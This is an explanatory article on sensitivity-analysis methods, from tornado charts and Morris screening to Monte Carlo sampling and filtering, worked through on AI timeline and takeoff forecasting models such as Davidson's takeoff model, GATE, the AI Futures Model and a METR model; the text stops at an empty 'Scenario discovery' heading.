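# Sensitivity analysis for multi-parameter models of AI risk

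## What does sensitivity analysis ask of a model of AI risk?

Sensitivity analysis is a family of methods for finding which of a model's uncertain inputs cause the uncertainty in its results. Engineers, climate scientists and biomedical researchers use it on models with too many inputs to judge by inspection. AI forecasters now use such models to turn guesses about chips, algorithms and research staff into estimates of when AI will automate some kind of work, how long it will then take to become far more capable, or how likely a catastrophe is. Some of these guesses rest on data and many rest on intuition, so a reader who sees a headline figure such as "2032" has good reason to wonder which guesses it depends on.

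### Parameters, outputs and the baseline

For sensitivity analysis, a model is a function, y = f(x₁, x₂, …, xₖ). The x's are the parameters, which are numbers that the user supplies and can change. The y is the output, the one result under study. A baseline is the set of best-guess parameter values from which the user measures changes.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, included a model small enough to work by hand in one of its 2026 updates. It concerns coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up programmers; at an uplift of 2 they get through their work twice as fast. The model assumes that (uplift − 1), the part of the speed that AI adds, doubles at a steady rate. The output is the wait until the Automated Coder, the milestone at which AI can replace an AI company's whole coding staff. With u for today's uplift, d for the doubling time in months and U for the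 uplift at the milestone:

months to wait = d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, gives median estimates of u = 2, d = 5 and U = 20. With those values as the baseline, the wait is about 21 months.

The inputs are uncertain, though. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound for today's uplift, while staff at the AI company Anthropic reported a geometric average of 4 in an April 2026 survey. An uplift of 1.04 gives a wait of about 44 months, and an uplift of 4 gives about 13. Uncertainty analysis measures how widely the output varies when the parameters are uncertain. Sensitivity analysis then finds how much of that variation comes from each parameter, which here would mean comparing the effects of u, d and U, each over its own plausible range.

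*Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) distinguishes uncertainty analysis, which addresses the question "How uncertain is the prediction?", from sensitivity analysis, which identifies the inputs responsible. It warns that economists often use "sensitivity analysis" for what other fields call uncertainty analysis. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) points out that analysts must estimate the size of an uncertainty before they can divide it among the inputs. A table of influential parameters is therefore incomplete without the spread of results.

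### Interaction and correlation

People often confuse interaction with statistical dependence between parameters, which leads to wrong analyses. Interaction is a property of the model, and means that the effect of one parameter depends on the value of another. For example, if the price of petrol rises by 10 cents per litre, a car journey that burns 6 litres costs 60 cents more, while one that burns 60 litres costs 6 euros more. Price and distance interact, even though nobody could guess the price of petrol from the length of the journey.

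Two parameters are correlated in someone's beliefs if learning the value of one changes what that person expects the other to be. For example, a shopper who finds the bread expensive in an unfamiliar shop will expect the milk to be expensive too. But the two prices do not interact in the bill, because a euro more on the milk adds a euro to the total whatever the bread costs.

The uplift formula has both. Lowering today's uplift from 2 to 1.5 halves the part that AI adds, so the trend needs one extra doubling. The resulting delay equals the doubling time, whether that is five months or three and a half, so the two parameters interact. Anyone can find this interaction by running the model.

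The correlation between today's uplift and its growth rate is harder to spot. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies that (uplift − 1) doubled about every two months. Suppose the earlier figure was right but programmers overstated the later one, and the true value was 2. Then (uplift − 1) rose from 0.25 to 1, which is two doublings in seven months, or one every three and a half months. So someone who learns that today's uplift is lower than reported should also expect slower growth. Running the model wouldn't reveal this correlation, because it comes from the evidence used to set the parameters, so the analyst has to add it by hand.

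### The models

Most models of AI progress use a few common quantities. One is effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a company doubles its chips and finds a training method that needs a third of the arithmetic, its effective compute grows sixfold. Another is time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. An AI with a two-hour horizon at 50 percent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours.

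The models also include a feedback loop in which AI takes over part of the work of improving AI, so better AI arrives sooner and takes over more of that work. Tom Davidson, whose model is discussed first below, conservatively guessed that AI able to do 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in AI research would speed up that research by a factor of about 1.3. This loop is the main reason intuition about the models' parameters so often fails.

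Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and explained it in 2023 in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*. The model is meant to estimate how abruptly AI will pass through the range of human ability. Its main output is the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. The research group Epoch AI coded the model and put it on a website, which it describes in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. The website lets visitors change the parameters and shows a summary of 10,000 runs with sampled values, along with a report on parameter importance that Epoch AI calls "superficial".

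*GATE* (2025) presents Epoch AI's own economic model. In it, investment buys effective compute, which automates tasks. Automation raises economic output, and part of that output is reinvested in AI. The model's results include gross world product, the share of tasks automated and the split of investment. The paper's equations and scenarios contain more than twenty named parameters, not counting starting values such as the initial stock of chips.

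The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, covers the date of the Automated Coder and the period from then until superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. It had 33 parameters in early 2026. That number may have changed later that year, when the forecasters added two ways of estimating the Automated Coder's date, one from uplift and one from company revenue, to the original method based on time horizon.

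Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, considered that model very complex and wrote a version with eight parameters. He described it in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which METR published in February 2026. Its output is the year in which AI automates more than 99 percent of AI research and development. Kwa spent about fifteen hours on it, calls the parameter values "basically educated guesses", and deliberately made several assumptions conservative.

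All four follow quantities through time. Another family of models has no time path and multiplies the probabilities of the steps leading to catastrophe. In an invented example, the probability is 0.8 that developers build a sufficiently powerful system, 0.3 that such a system pursues goals nobody intended, and 0.25 that people then fail to stop it, which gives a result of 0.06. Each number is conditional on the steps before it. The numbers interact, so the effect of changing one depends on the others. Raising the last number to 0.5 adds 6 percentage points to the result, but it would add 12 if the middle number were 0.6.

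### What the analysis is for

The most common aim is to decide what to study next. According to *A model and sensitivity analysis of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016), the most important parameter is the one that would reduce the variance of the output most if the analyst could fix it at its true value. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) distinguishes this from ranking, which needs only the order of the parameters and not the size of their effects. Someone allocating a research budget needs the sizes, because a ranking doesn't show whether the top parameter is far ahead of the next or barely ahead.

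The 2016 definition identifies the best parameter to research only if all parameters are equally hard to estimate, which is clearly not true in models of AI risk. Kwa lists several practical ways to estimate how much of AI research AI had automated by 2026, including randomised trials of uplift, transcripts of coding sessions and asking staff at the laboratories. It is much harder to think of an experiment that would settle how steeply the difficulty of software progress rises over efficiency gains that nobody has yet made. A parameter lower down the list may well be the better one to study.

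The opposite aim is to find parameters that hardly matter, fix them at any reasonable value and ignore them. This would help a lot in a model with 33 inputs. But the analysis only covers the range that somebody chose for each parameter. A parameter can seem harmless because it has little effect on the model's output, or because the modeler was overconfident and gave it a narrow range, and the result of the analysis is the same in both cases.

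Changing parameters can also reveal mistakes. Epoch AI warns that the procedure for solving GATE can fail for some parameter values, and advises users who get an odd result to change the settings slightly and see whether the output changes a lot. If it does, the odd result may come from the solver rather than the economics.

Other mistakes are in the assumptions, and Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example. Davidson thought the step in effective compute from AI that can do 1 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that can do 20 percent was probably about as large as the step from 20 percent to all of them. But if full automation takes a training run of 10³⁰ operations and each step is a factor of 10,000, AI that can do 1 percent of tasks would need only 10²² operations. Developers had already trained systems with more than a hundred times that amount, yet AI revenues were far below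 the roughly $500 billion a year that 1 percent of the world's cognitive work would be worth. Davidson therefore made the lower step half the size of the upper one (in powers of ten), against his own best guess, so that users could try large steps without contradicting what they could already observe.

Most readers of a forecast want to know whether its conclusion holds under other reasonable inputs, and answering that requires a different kind of search. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) calls the task of finding which parameter values produce a particular behaviour "mapping", and notes that most sensitivity analysis techniques can rank or screen parameters but cannot map. For example, a ranking might show that the doubling time of uplift matters most for the date of the Automated Coder, but it would not show which combinations of values push that date past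 2040.

A model's equations may be wrong as well as its parameter values, which is called structural uncertainty. The GATE paper acknowledges that trying out plausible ranges "cannot fully address deeper structural limitations", such as the absence of training data from its model. Kwa partly tested structural uncertainty by modifying the AI Futures Model. He removed time horizon and research taste (skill in choosing research directions and experiments) and assumed that AI never quite automates all research. In most runs, extremely powerful AI still arrived in the 2030s. This is some evidence that the result is robust to changes in structure, but weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models would be, because he kept much of the original structure.

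### The answer depends on the output

No parameter is important in general. It is important for some output, and two outputs of one model can give very different lists.

Research taste is an example. The AI Futures Model describes it with about six parameters, which matter most after AI has automated coding, when further progress depends on how fast AI's research judgement improves. They can lengthen or shorten takeoff, the period between an early automation milestone and a much more capable AI, while hardly changing the date on which it begins. Kwa could leave them out because he was forecasting only dates. An analyst who ran a sensitivity analysis on the date of the Automated Coder, and then fixed every parameter that seemed not to matter, would leave out much of what determines how long people have to react afterwards.

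A parameter can also push two outputs in opposite directions. In the Full Takeoff Model, one input sets how much more effective compute AI needs to do all cognitive tasks than to do 20 percent of them. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times more. Widening that gap while holding the requirement for full automation fixed makes takeoff longer but brings full automation earlier, because AI that can do 20 percent of tasks appears sooner and has more time to speed up research. Lowering the requirement for full automation shortens both takeoff and the time until full automation. When Davidson cut his median requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ operations, his probability of a takeoff shorter than one year rose from about 25 to about 40 percent.

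The definition of an output can matter as much as a parameter. Davidson gives a 25 percent probability of a takeoff in under one year, measured from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks in the whole economy. If the start and end of takeoff are defined by AI research and development tasks instead, the probability drops to about 10 percent. He expects AI to automate its own field before the rest of the economy, so by the time it could automate 20 percent of tasks economy-wide, it would already have taken over more than 20 percent of AI research, and progress would already be faster.

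## What does changing one parameter at a time show and miss?

One-at-a-time analysis changes one parameter while keeping all the others at their baseline values. Visitors to a model's website do this when they drag one slider and watch the predicted date change. In *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, Saltelli and Annoni (2010) called it the most popular practice in the literature and offered a "possibly definitive argument" against it. Modellers still use it, partly out of habit and partly for good reasons.

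### From the baseline to a tornado chart

The analyst runs the model once with every parameter at its baseline value, then picks a low and a high value for each parameter, ideally the ends of its plausible range. The analyst runs the model with the first parameter at its low value and again at its high value, returns it to baseline, and repeats this for each of the other parameters. A model with k parameters needs 2k + 1 runs, which is 7 for the uplift formula, 17 for Kwa's eight-parameter model and 67 for the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model.

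In the uplift formula, today's uplift might be as low as Kokotajlo's 1.04 or as high as the 4 from Anthropic's survey. For illustration, this example also assumes a doubling time between 2 and 8 months and an uplift at the milestone between 10 and 40. The baseline wait is 21.2 months.

| Parameter | Low value | High value | Wait at low value (months) | Wait at high value (months) | Elasticity at baseline |
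|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's uplift, u | 1.04 | 4 | 44.5 | 13.3 | −0.68 |
| Doubling time, d | 2 | 8 | 8.5 | 34.0 | 1.00 |
| Uplift at the milestone, U | 10 | 40 | 15.8 | 26.4 | 0.36 |

A tornado chart draws each row as a horizontal bar running from one result to the other. The longest bar goes on top, so the stack narrows towards the bottom. In this example, today's uplift is at the top and the uplift at the milestone is at the bottom.

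The last column comes from a version of the method that uses very small steps. The local derivative, ∂y/∂xᵢ, is the slope of the output at the baseline as one parameter changes. An extra month of doubling time adds 4.2 months to the wait, while today's uplift has a slope of −7.2 months per unit. Nobody can compare those two numbers directly, because one is per month and the other per unit of uplift. Elasticity removes the units:

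elasticity = (∂y/∂xᵢ) × (xᵢ / y)

Elasticity is the percentage change in the output for a 1 percent change in the parameter. If the doubling time rises by 1 percent, the wait also rises by 1 percent.

The doubling time ranks first by elasticity, but today's uplift ranks first in the tornado chart. Both parameters vary by a factor of about four, but the result becomes much more sensitive to today's uplift as it approaches 1, where AI adds almost nothing and the trend has many more doublings to go. At an uplift of 1.04 the elasticity is −4.2, six times its size at the baseline. The slope at one point can therefore be a poor guide to how the result changes across the range.

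Elasticities also don't measure how uncertain a parameter is. If forecasters knew the doubling time to within half a month, its bar would shrink to about 4 months, but its elasticity would still be 1.

### Why modellers like it

Changing one parameter at a time takes few runs. A tornado chart for 33 parameters takes 67, while testing every combination of low and high values would take 2³³, or about 8.6 billion. If a run takes a minute, the 67 runs take a little over an hour.

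Changing one parameter at a time also makes it clear what caused each change in the result. If the analyst changes only the doubling time and the predicted wait gets longer, the increase must come from the doubling time. This makes the results easy to explain to people who won't read the code.

Changing one parameter at a time also helps expose coding errors. In the uplift formula, doubling d must double the wait, and raising U must lengthen it. If raising U shortens the wait, the modeller has probably inverted a fraction. If a parameter that ought to matter has no effect, the code may never use it. In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli and his co-authors make a stronger claim for global sensitivity analysis, which varies all the parameters together. They write that analysts rarely run one without finding errors, because moving more parameters makes a model more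 likely to crash or misbehave. But after such a crash, the analyst has to work out which of many changes caused it.

Some reasons for changing one parameter at a time are less respectable. The preprint of *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* observes that modellers often feel comfortable at the baseline and don't want to move far from it. A global analysis may also give an embarrassingly wide range of results. Someone who commissions a cost-benefit study may not want to hear that the project could bring either large gains or large losses.

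### When effects do not add up

One-at-a-time results tell the whole story if the effects of the parameters add up, meaning that the model has the form

y = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₖ(xₖ)

If the parameters do not interact, moving one from its baseline to its high value changes the output by the same amount whatever the values of the others. The analyst can then find the result of any combination of the tested values by adding the separate changes to the baseline output.

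Changing one parameter at a time can miss all the variation in a model that simply multiplies two parameters. Suppose Y = X₁ × X₂, where both parameters range from −1 to 1 and the baseline is (0, 0). Setting either parameter to 1 or −1 while the other stays at 0 gives Y = 0. All five runs, including the baseline, return zero, both derivatives at the baseline are zero, and the tornado chart has no bars. Yet Y equals 1 when both parameters are 1, and −1 when one is 1 and the other is −1. An analyst who trusted the chart would conclude that both parameters could safely be fixed, although their interaction causes all the variation in Y.

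Modellers create a baseline of exactly zero whenever they add a feature and leave it switched off. Suppose a forecast includes a regulatory pause, and the expected delay is the probability of the pause times its length. If the baseline probability is zero, changing the length from six months to five years doesn't change the expected delay, so the length seems unimportant even though it would matter if the probability were above zero.

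More often the method detects an effect but gets its size wrong. In the uplift example, the three changes that lengthen the wait add 23.2, 12.7 and 5.2 months when made separately. Adding these to the baseline gives 62 months, but making all three changes together gives 79, because the longer doubling time also applies to each extra doubling. This slow combination isn't especially unlikely, given the correlation between today's uplift and its growth rate. The three changes that shorten the wait give 3 months when made together. The model's results therefore run from 3 to 79 months, while the table runs only from 8.5 to 44.5. Saltelli and his co-authors found papers that reported this narrower kind of range as the model's uncertainty.

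Changing several parameters together can also produce behaviour that no single change reveals. In *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (UABDivulga, 2016), Andrea Saltelli gives the example of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only for a particular combination of inputs. An analyst who returned each input to its baseline before changing the next would never discover the explosion.

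### The geometric argument

Saltelli and Annoni's argument is about how few combinations the method comes near. Rescale every parameter so that its range has length 1. The possible combinations of two parameters then fill a square, those of three fill a cube, and those of k fill a k-dimensional cube, with the baseline at the centre. Moving one parameter to the end of its range takes the analyst a distance of ½ from the centre, to the middle of a face and never to a corner. Every one-at-a-time point therefore lies within the ball of radius ½ that just touches the faces. The ball fills this share of the cube:

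π^(k/2) / [2ᵏ × Γ(k/2 + 1)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

| Number of parameters | Share of the cube inside the ball |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.785 |
| 3 | 0.524 |
| 8 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.0025 |
| 33 | about 2 in 10¹⁶ |

With ten parameters, more than 99.75 percent of the cube lies outside the ball. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* describes that part as "totally unexplored" and adds that the method doesn't explore the inside of the ball either. It only visits points on a cross through the centre.

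The exact percentages depend on the shape drawn around the points. If the analyst joins the outermost points with flat faces instead of drawing a ball around them, the shape fills a sixth of the cube in three dimensions and about one part in 3.6 million in ten dimensions. Both shapes contain the same points, so neither number measures how much the analyst failed to learn. Any practical set of runs, even a thousand points chosen at random, leaves nearly all of a 33-dimensional cube empty.

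A model may behave predictably even in regions that the runs never visit. If the parameters' effects are additive, 67 runs are enough to calculate the result at all 8.6 billion corners of the parameter space. The existence of unvisited regions therefore doesn't show whether a particular model behaves strangely away from the baseline.

Changing one parameter at a time tests unrepresentative points. Each point in a tornado chart moves one parameter to an extreme of its range and leaves the other 32 at their best guesses, whereas reality is likely to differ from the baseline by a moderate amount in many parameters at once. In a 33-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a typical random point lies about 1.66 from the centre, more than three times as far as any point in the chart. A thousand random points leave gaps in the cube, but they are typical of the combinations that the analyst considers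 possible.

This matters much less for a small model. Kwa's model has eight parameters, which give only 256 combinations of low and high values, so a modeler can run them all.

### How common is the problem?

Saltelli and seven colleagues reviewed highly cited papers. They searched Scopus for English-language journal articles from 2012 to 2017 with "sensitivity analysis", "uncertainty" and "model" or "modelling" in the title, abstract or keywords, and found about 6,000. They took the twenty most cited in each of 19 fields, many of which overlapped, and read 324 articles. They discarded 44 that contained no relevant analysis or varied only one input, and kept 280.

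In the version published in 2019, 34 percent of the papers used one-at-a-time methods for sensitivity analysis, 41 percent used global methods, and the other 25 percent had an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis. Global methods appeared in more than 70 percent of papers in immunology and microbiology, but in only about 10 percent in pharmacology and toxicology.

The review's abstract says that 42 percent of the papers failed to explore the inputs properly. Adding up the table of results by field gives the same percentage, with 215 one-at-a-time analyses and 297 global ones, but that table counts a paper once for every field it belongs to. The conclusion gives "up to 65%", which is more than the one-at-a-time and unclear papers combined, so it may include faulty uncertainty analyses. The conclusion also gives a lower figure of just over 20 percent, which rests on the generous assumption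 that every model of unclear form is linear and therefore suits one-at-a-time analysis. The 34 percent figure is the safest estimate of how many papers used the method, and the 20 percent figure is closer to how many clearly shouldn't have.

The reviewers classified methods without rerunning the models, so the review does not show how many rankings would have changed. They call an analysis "false" when its design could not justify its conclusions, though some of those conclusions may still have been right.

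Keyword counts make the situation look worse. Saltelli's 2016 article put the share of faulty analyses at 96 percent for 2014. Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues (2024), in *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis*, searched 16,513 documents and found that global methods accounted for roughly a fifth. Such searches miss papers that use a simple global method, such as a scatterplot of random runs, without calling it global. They also include ordinary papers, not just highly cited ones, so part of the difference could be real.

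Researchers in medicine and economics often vary all the inputs together to find the spread of results, then draw a tornado chart, which changes one input at a time, to decide which inputs matter. This seems especially wasteful, because plotting the existing runs against each input would account for the other inputs' uncertainty without any new runs.

### Repeating the steps from other starting points

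An analyst can change one parameter at a time without always starting from the baseline. Borgonovo and Rabitti (2023), in *Screening*, compare steps from the baseline towards a changed case with steps back from that changed case. In the product example, setting X₁ to 1 from (0, 0) leaves Y unchanged, while setting X₁ back to 0 from (1, 1) lowers Y by 1. The difference between the two effects is due to interaction, which here accounts for the entire drop in Y.

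In the uplift formula, lowering today's uplift from 2 to 1.04 adds 23 months to the wait if the other parameters stay at their baseline values. In the slow case, where all three parameters have the values that lengthen the wait, restoring only today's uplift to 2 shortens the wait by 37 months. The extra 14 months come from the interaction between today's uplift and the doubling time. For 33 parameters, the whole comparison needs 68 runs, one more than a tornado chart, but it covers only one changed case.

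Max Morris took the idea further in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, published in 1991. His method takes one-at-a-time steps from many randomly chosen points. The result of each step is an elementary effect:

EEᵢ = [f(x₁, …, xᵢ + Δ, …, xₖ) − f(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₖ)] / Δ

Here Δ is the size of the step, usually after rescaling every parameter to run from 0 to 1. Rescaling matters because a step of 1 covers a probability's entire range but is trivial for a number of chips. Pujol highly recommends rescaling parameters of different magnitudes in the documentation for *morris*, a widely available implementation in R.

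The method saves runs by not resetting each parameter before changing the next. The analyst starts from a random point and changes one parameter at a time until each has changed once. For k parameters, this takes k + 1 runs and gives one elementary effect per parameter. The analyst does this from r different starting points, for a total of r × (k + 1) runs. With 33 parameters and 20 starting points, the method takes 20 × 34 = 680 runs, about ten times as many as a tornado chart.

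Two summaries of the elementary effects are especially useful:

μᵢ* = the average of |EEᵢ| over the r repetitions

σᵢ = the standard deviation of EEᵢ over the r repetitions

The first measures how much the parameter matters overall. Morris originally used the plain average, in which positive and negative effects can cancel out. In the product example, the elementary effect of X₁ is the value of X₂ at that point. If X₂ is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the plain average is close to zero, and X₁ would wrongly look unimportant, as it did in the tornado chart. The average absolute effect is about 0.5, which shows that X₁ matters.

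The standard deviation, σ, measures how much a parameter's effect depends on the starting point, and is zero if the effect is the same everywhere. In the uplift formula, an extra month of doubling time adds only 1.6 months to the wait if today's uplift is 4 and the milestone is at 10, but it adds 9.9 months if today's uplift is 1.04 and the milestone is at 40. The doubling time would therefore have a large σ. The cause must be interaction, because the wait rises in a straight line with the doubling time when the other two parameters are fixed.

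The cause of a large σ is usually less clear. For Y = X², the effect of a step also depends on where it starts, even though X has no other parameter to interact with. A large σ therefore shows that a parameter interacts with others, acts non-linearly or does both, and the analyst needs further runs to find out which.

Morris designed the method for complicated models with many inputs. It doesn't require that only a few parameters matter, that raising a parameter always moves the output in the same direction, or that a simple polynomial can approximate the model. This makes it a sensible first test for a model with 33 parameters. An analyst can then set aside parameters with a small μ* and spend more runs on the rest.

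Morris's method can still miss a rare combination. If the dangerous region in Saltelli's chemical example took up a thousandth of the possible combinations, 680 runs spread evenly over them would land in it less than once on average. μ* and σ also don't give the share of the output's variance that each parameter causes. Borgonovo and Rabitti derive an exact relationship between Morris's measures and the total index, which does measure such a share, but an analyst who wants the shares would normally estimate them directly.

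## How does Monte Carlo sampling explore many parameters at once?

Monte Carlo sampling runs the model many times, drawing a new value for every parameter in each run. This avoids the unrepresentative points used in a tornado chart, and the same runs can be used for both uncertainty analysis and sensitivity analysis.

### From distributions to a forecast

The analyst first chooses a probability distribution for each parameter. Some distributions come from measurements, such as the past growth of computing power. Others come from asking experts, and many are guesses. For METR's eight-parameter model, Kwa took ranges from other forecasting models and from asking around. He used triangular distributions, in which the probability rises linearly from the minimum to a peak and then falls linearly to the maximum. One covers what he calls automation slowness, 1/v. Software efficiency has to grow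 by a factor of e^(1/v) to take automation from 50 to 73 percent of AI research tasks. Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2, so the required gain is between 4.5-fold and 67-fold.

Next, the analyst draws one value from every distribution, runs the model with those values, and saves them with the result. If parameters are correlated, the draws have to reflect that. In the uplift formula, one draw might give an uplift of 1.6 today, a doubling time of 6.2 months and an uplift of 14 at the milestone, which makes the wait 27.5 months.

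Each of the 10,000 draws produces one wait. When the waits are sorted from shortest to longest, the 1,000th is the 10th percentile and the 5,000th is about the median. The share of waits below 12 months is the model's probability that the Automated Coder arrives within a year. That probability reflects the beliefs of whoever supplied the distributions, so the *Monte Carlo analysis* of the Full Takeoff Model describes its samples as drawn "according to Tom Davidson's beliefs".

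### Sampling error and the larger error behind it

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives 38 percent as the share of simulations with a particular kind of runaway progress. In these simulations, once AI has automated all AI research, better research taste would be enough by itself to make each doubling of AI's research speed-up come faster than the last. A second batch of runs would give a slightly different share. If each run is an independent random draw that reaches the outcome with probability p, the share among N runs has a standard error of

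√[p(1 − p) / N]

For p = 0.38 and N = 10,000, the standard error is 0.49 percentage points, so about 95 percent of batches of that size would give a figure between 37 and 39 percent. With 100 runs, the standard error would be 4.9 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula, so a model with 33 parameters needs no more runs for this purpose than a model with three.

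The probabilities of rare outcomes are harder to estimate. If the true probability is 0.1 percent, only about ten of 10,000 runs produce the outcome, and the standard error is nearly a third of the probability.

Running a model more times does not correct a badly chosen input distribution, and the resulting error can be large. *Review of Sensitivity Analysis Methods and Experience for Geological Disposal* (Bolado-Lavin and Costescu Badea, 2008) describes a reactor safety system with a modelled failure probability of about 4 percent. Moving the mean of one uncertain input by up to 15 percent in either direction gave failure probabilities from about 2 to 11 percent. By comparison, the sampling error of a 4 percent probability after 10,000 runs is 0.2 percentage points.

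They got those figures without running the reactor model again. Each saved run gets a weight equal to the probability density of its parameter values under the new distribution divided by their density under the old one. Runs that are more likely under the new distribution therefore count for more. The new distribution has to stay within the range of the old one, because weighting can't add parameter values that were never sampled. If the two distributions differ a lot, a few runs carry most of the weight and the sampling error grows. It therefore makes sense to sample wide ranges at the start and narrow them later by weighting.

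The exact shape of a distribution may matter less. In *A Practical Approach to Sensitivity Testing of System Dynamics Models*, Ford, Amlin and Backus (1983) studied a model of American electricity companies with 45 uncertain parameters. Replacing the uniform distributions with equivalent normal ones left the spread of results and the correlations unchanged.

### Where to put the runs

Random points form clumps and leave gaps because each point is drawn independently. Michael McKay and colleagues at Los Alamos developed Latin hypercube sampling for simulations of nuclear reactor accidents, which took so much computer time that the laboratory could do only a few runs. For N runs, the analyst divides each parameter's range into N intervals of equal probability and draws one value from each interval. The analyst then shuffles each parameter's values and combines them across parameters.

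Suppose the analyst can run the uplift formula only four times, with today's uplift fixed at 2. The doubling time is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 8 months, and the uplift at the milestone anywhere from 10 to 40. One shuffle gives the (doubling time, milestone uplift) pairs (2.9, 21), (4.4, 38), (5.6, 12) and (7.1, 29). The table shows the resulting waits in months.

| Uplift at the milestone | Doubling time 2–3.5 | Doubling time 3.5–5 | Doubling time 5–6.5 | Doubling time 6.5–8 |
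|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32.5–40 | | 22.9 | | |
| 25–32.5 | | | | 34.1 |
| 17.5–25 | 12.5 | | | |
| 10–17.5 | | | 19.4 | |

Every row and every column contains exactly one run. The average wait in these runs is 22.2 months, close to the exact average of 22.4 over all possible values, though four runs will not always come so close. Of the 24 ways to shuffle four values, 8 put all the runs into two diagonally opposite quarters of the table. Long doubling times might then always come with high milestones, making it impossible to separate their effects.

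Sobol sequences avoid this because they are fixed lists of points, built so that each new point falls into a gap left by the earlier ones. In two dimensions, the first four points put one run in every row, column and quarter of the table. Such lists are called low-discrepancy sequences, where discrepancy measures how far the points depart from an even spread.

*Exploring multi-dimensional spaces* (Kucherenko, Albrecht and Saltelli, 2015) compared the three methods on test functions with known averages. The error of random sampling always shrank roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of runs, so ten times the accuracy required a hundred times as many runs. Latin hypercube sampling did clearly better only when all the inputs mattered about equally and interacted little. It spreads each parameter's values evenly, which removes most of the error due to their separate effects but leaves the error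 due to interactions. The error shrank fastest with Sobol sequences on every function tested. On one function with 360 inputs, of which only a few were important, a Sobol sequence came close to the right answer after about 16 points, while the other methods needed about 512. This advantage fades when many inputs matter equally and interact strongly.

The analyst can also extend a random sample or a Sobol sequence one run at a time and stop when the results settle, whereas adding a run to a Latin hypercube means redoing the whole design. Sobol sequences are therefore the best default. If the model runs in a fraction of a second, though, the choice hardly matters, and the analyst's effort is better spent on the parameter distributions.

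### Reading sensitivity from the saved runs

The simplest tool is a scatterplot of the output against one parameter, with a dot for each run. A sloping band of dots means the parameter has a strong effect even while the other parameters vary. A plot can also show a threshold or bend that a single number would hide.

Rank correlation, also called Spearman correlation, measures how consistently the output rises or falls with the parameter. The analyst ranks the values of each from 1 to N and correlates the ranks. If the four runs above are sorted by doubling time, their waits rank 1, 3, 2, 4, which gives a correlation of 0.8. If the runs are sorted by the uplift at the milestone, their waits rank 2, 1, 4, 3, which gives 0.6. Four runs are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the calculation is the same for 10,000.

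Rank correlation helps when an output spans several orders of magnitude, as AI software efficiency does. In a nuclear waste example from Bolado-Lavin and Costescu Badea, the ordinary correlation between an input and the radiation dose was only −0.25, because a few huge values dominated it, while the rank correlation was −0.71. Rank correlation still fails when the output rises and then falls as an input increases. It is also zero for both parameters of the product Y = X₁ × X₂ if each varies evenly between −1 and 1.

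The sign of a correlation can change over time, so an analysis of a single year can miss part of a parameter's effect. In the electricity model, Ford and colleagues found that faster growth in demand was correlated with more burning of oil and gas in the 1980s and less in the 1990s. At first the companies could meet the extra demand only with the plants they had, but it also led them to build coal and nuclear plants that later replaced the old ones.

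In his sensitivity analysis for METR, Kwa held one parameter at a series of values, sampled the others each time and plotted the conditional median date of 99 percent automation. The overall median is mid-2032. It moves to 2034 if β, which sets how quickly further software improvements get harder to find, is 0.9, near the top of its range. It reaches 2036 only if automation slowness is above 3.6. Kwa concluded that dates after 2036 would need high values of both parameters. This is plausible, but the medians don't establish it, because half the runs at any setting reach 99 percent automation later than the median. A direct test would be to check the parameter values of the runs that finish after 2036.

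### Monte Carlo filtering

In Monte Carlo filtering, the analyst divides the runs into those that reach a chosen outcome and those that don't, then compares the two groups' values for each parameter. A common measure of the difference is the Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if the groups' values don't overlap at all.

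*Factor Mapping and Metamodelling* (Ratto, Pagano and Young, 2007) uses the example Y = X₁ + X₂, where each parameter varies evenly between 0 and 1 and the outcome is Y > 1. X₁ is below 0.5 in a quarter of the runs that reach the outcome and in three quarters of the rest. The Smirnov statistic is therefore 0.5, and X₁ clearly matters. The runs that reach the outcome also show a correlation of −0.45 between X₁ and X₂, although the analyst drew them independently. When X₁ is low, Y exceeds 1 only if X₂ is high, so the correlation is a clue to which combinations produce the outcome.

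A parameter can strongly affect the outcome and still have a Smirnov statistic of zero. In the product example, Y is positive when both parameters have the same sign, and X₁ is as likely to be negative among those runs as among the others. The two parameters have a correlation of 0.75 within that group, which reveals the pattern, but the Smirnov statistic and the correlations can both miss a pattern involving three or more parameters. Ratto and colleagues also warn that in models with more than 20 parameters, often barely 5 percent of runs reach the outcome. At that rate, 10,000 runs yield 500 useful ones, but 100 runs yield only five.

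The AI Futures Project filtered its runs to see whether early automation is associated with fast takeoff. In 17 percent of all runs, research taste alone would make each doubling of AI's research speed-up take less than about 70 percent as long as the one before. The share rises to 35 percent among runs that reach a "superhuman coder" (a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder) in 2027. It is higher partly because some parameters strengthen the effects of automation both before and after that milestone. But the forecasters also specified a correlation between how quickly coding and research taste improve, so the difference partly reflects their own assumption.

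### Scenario discovery

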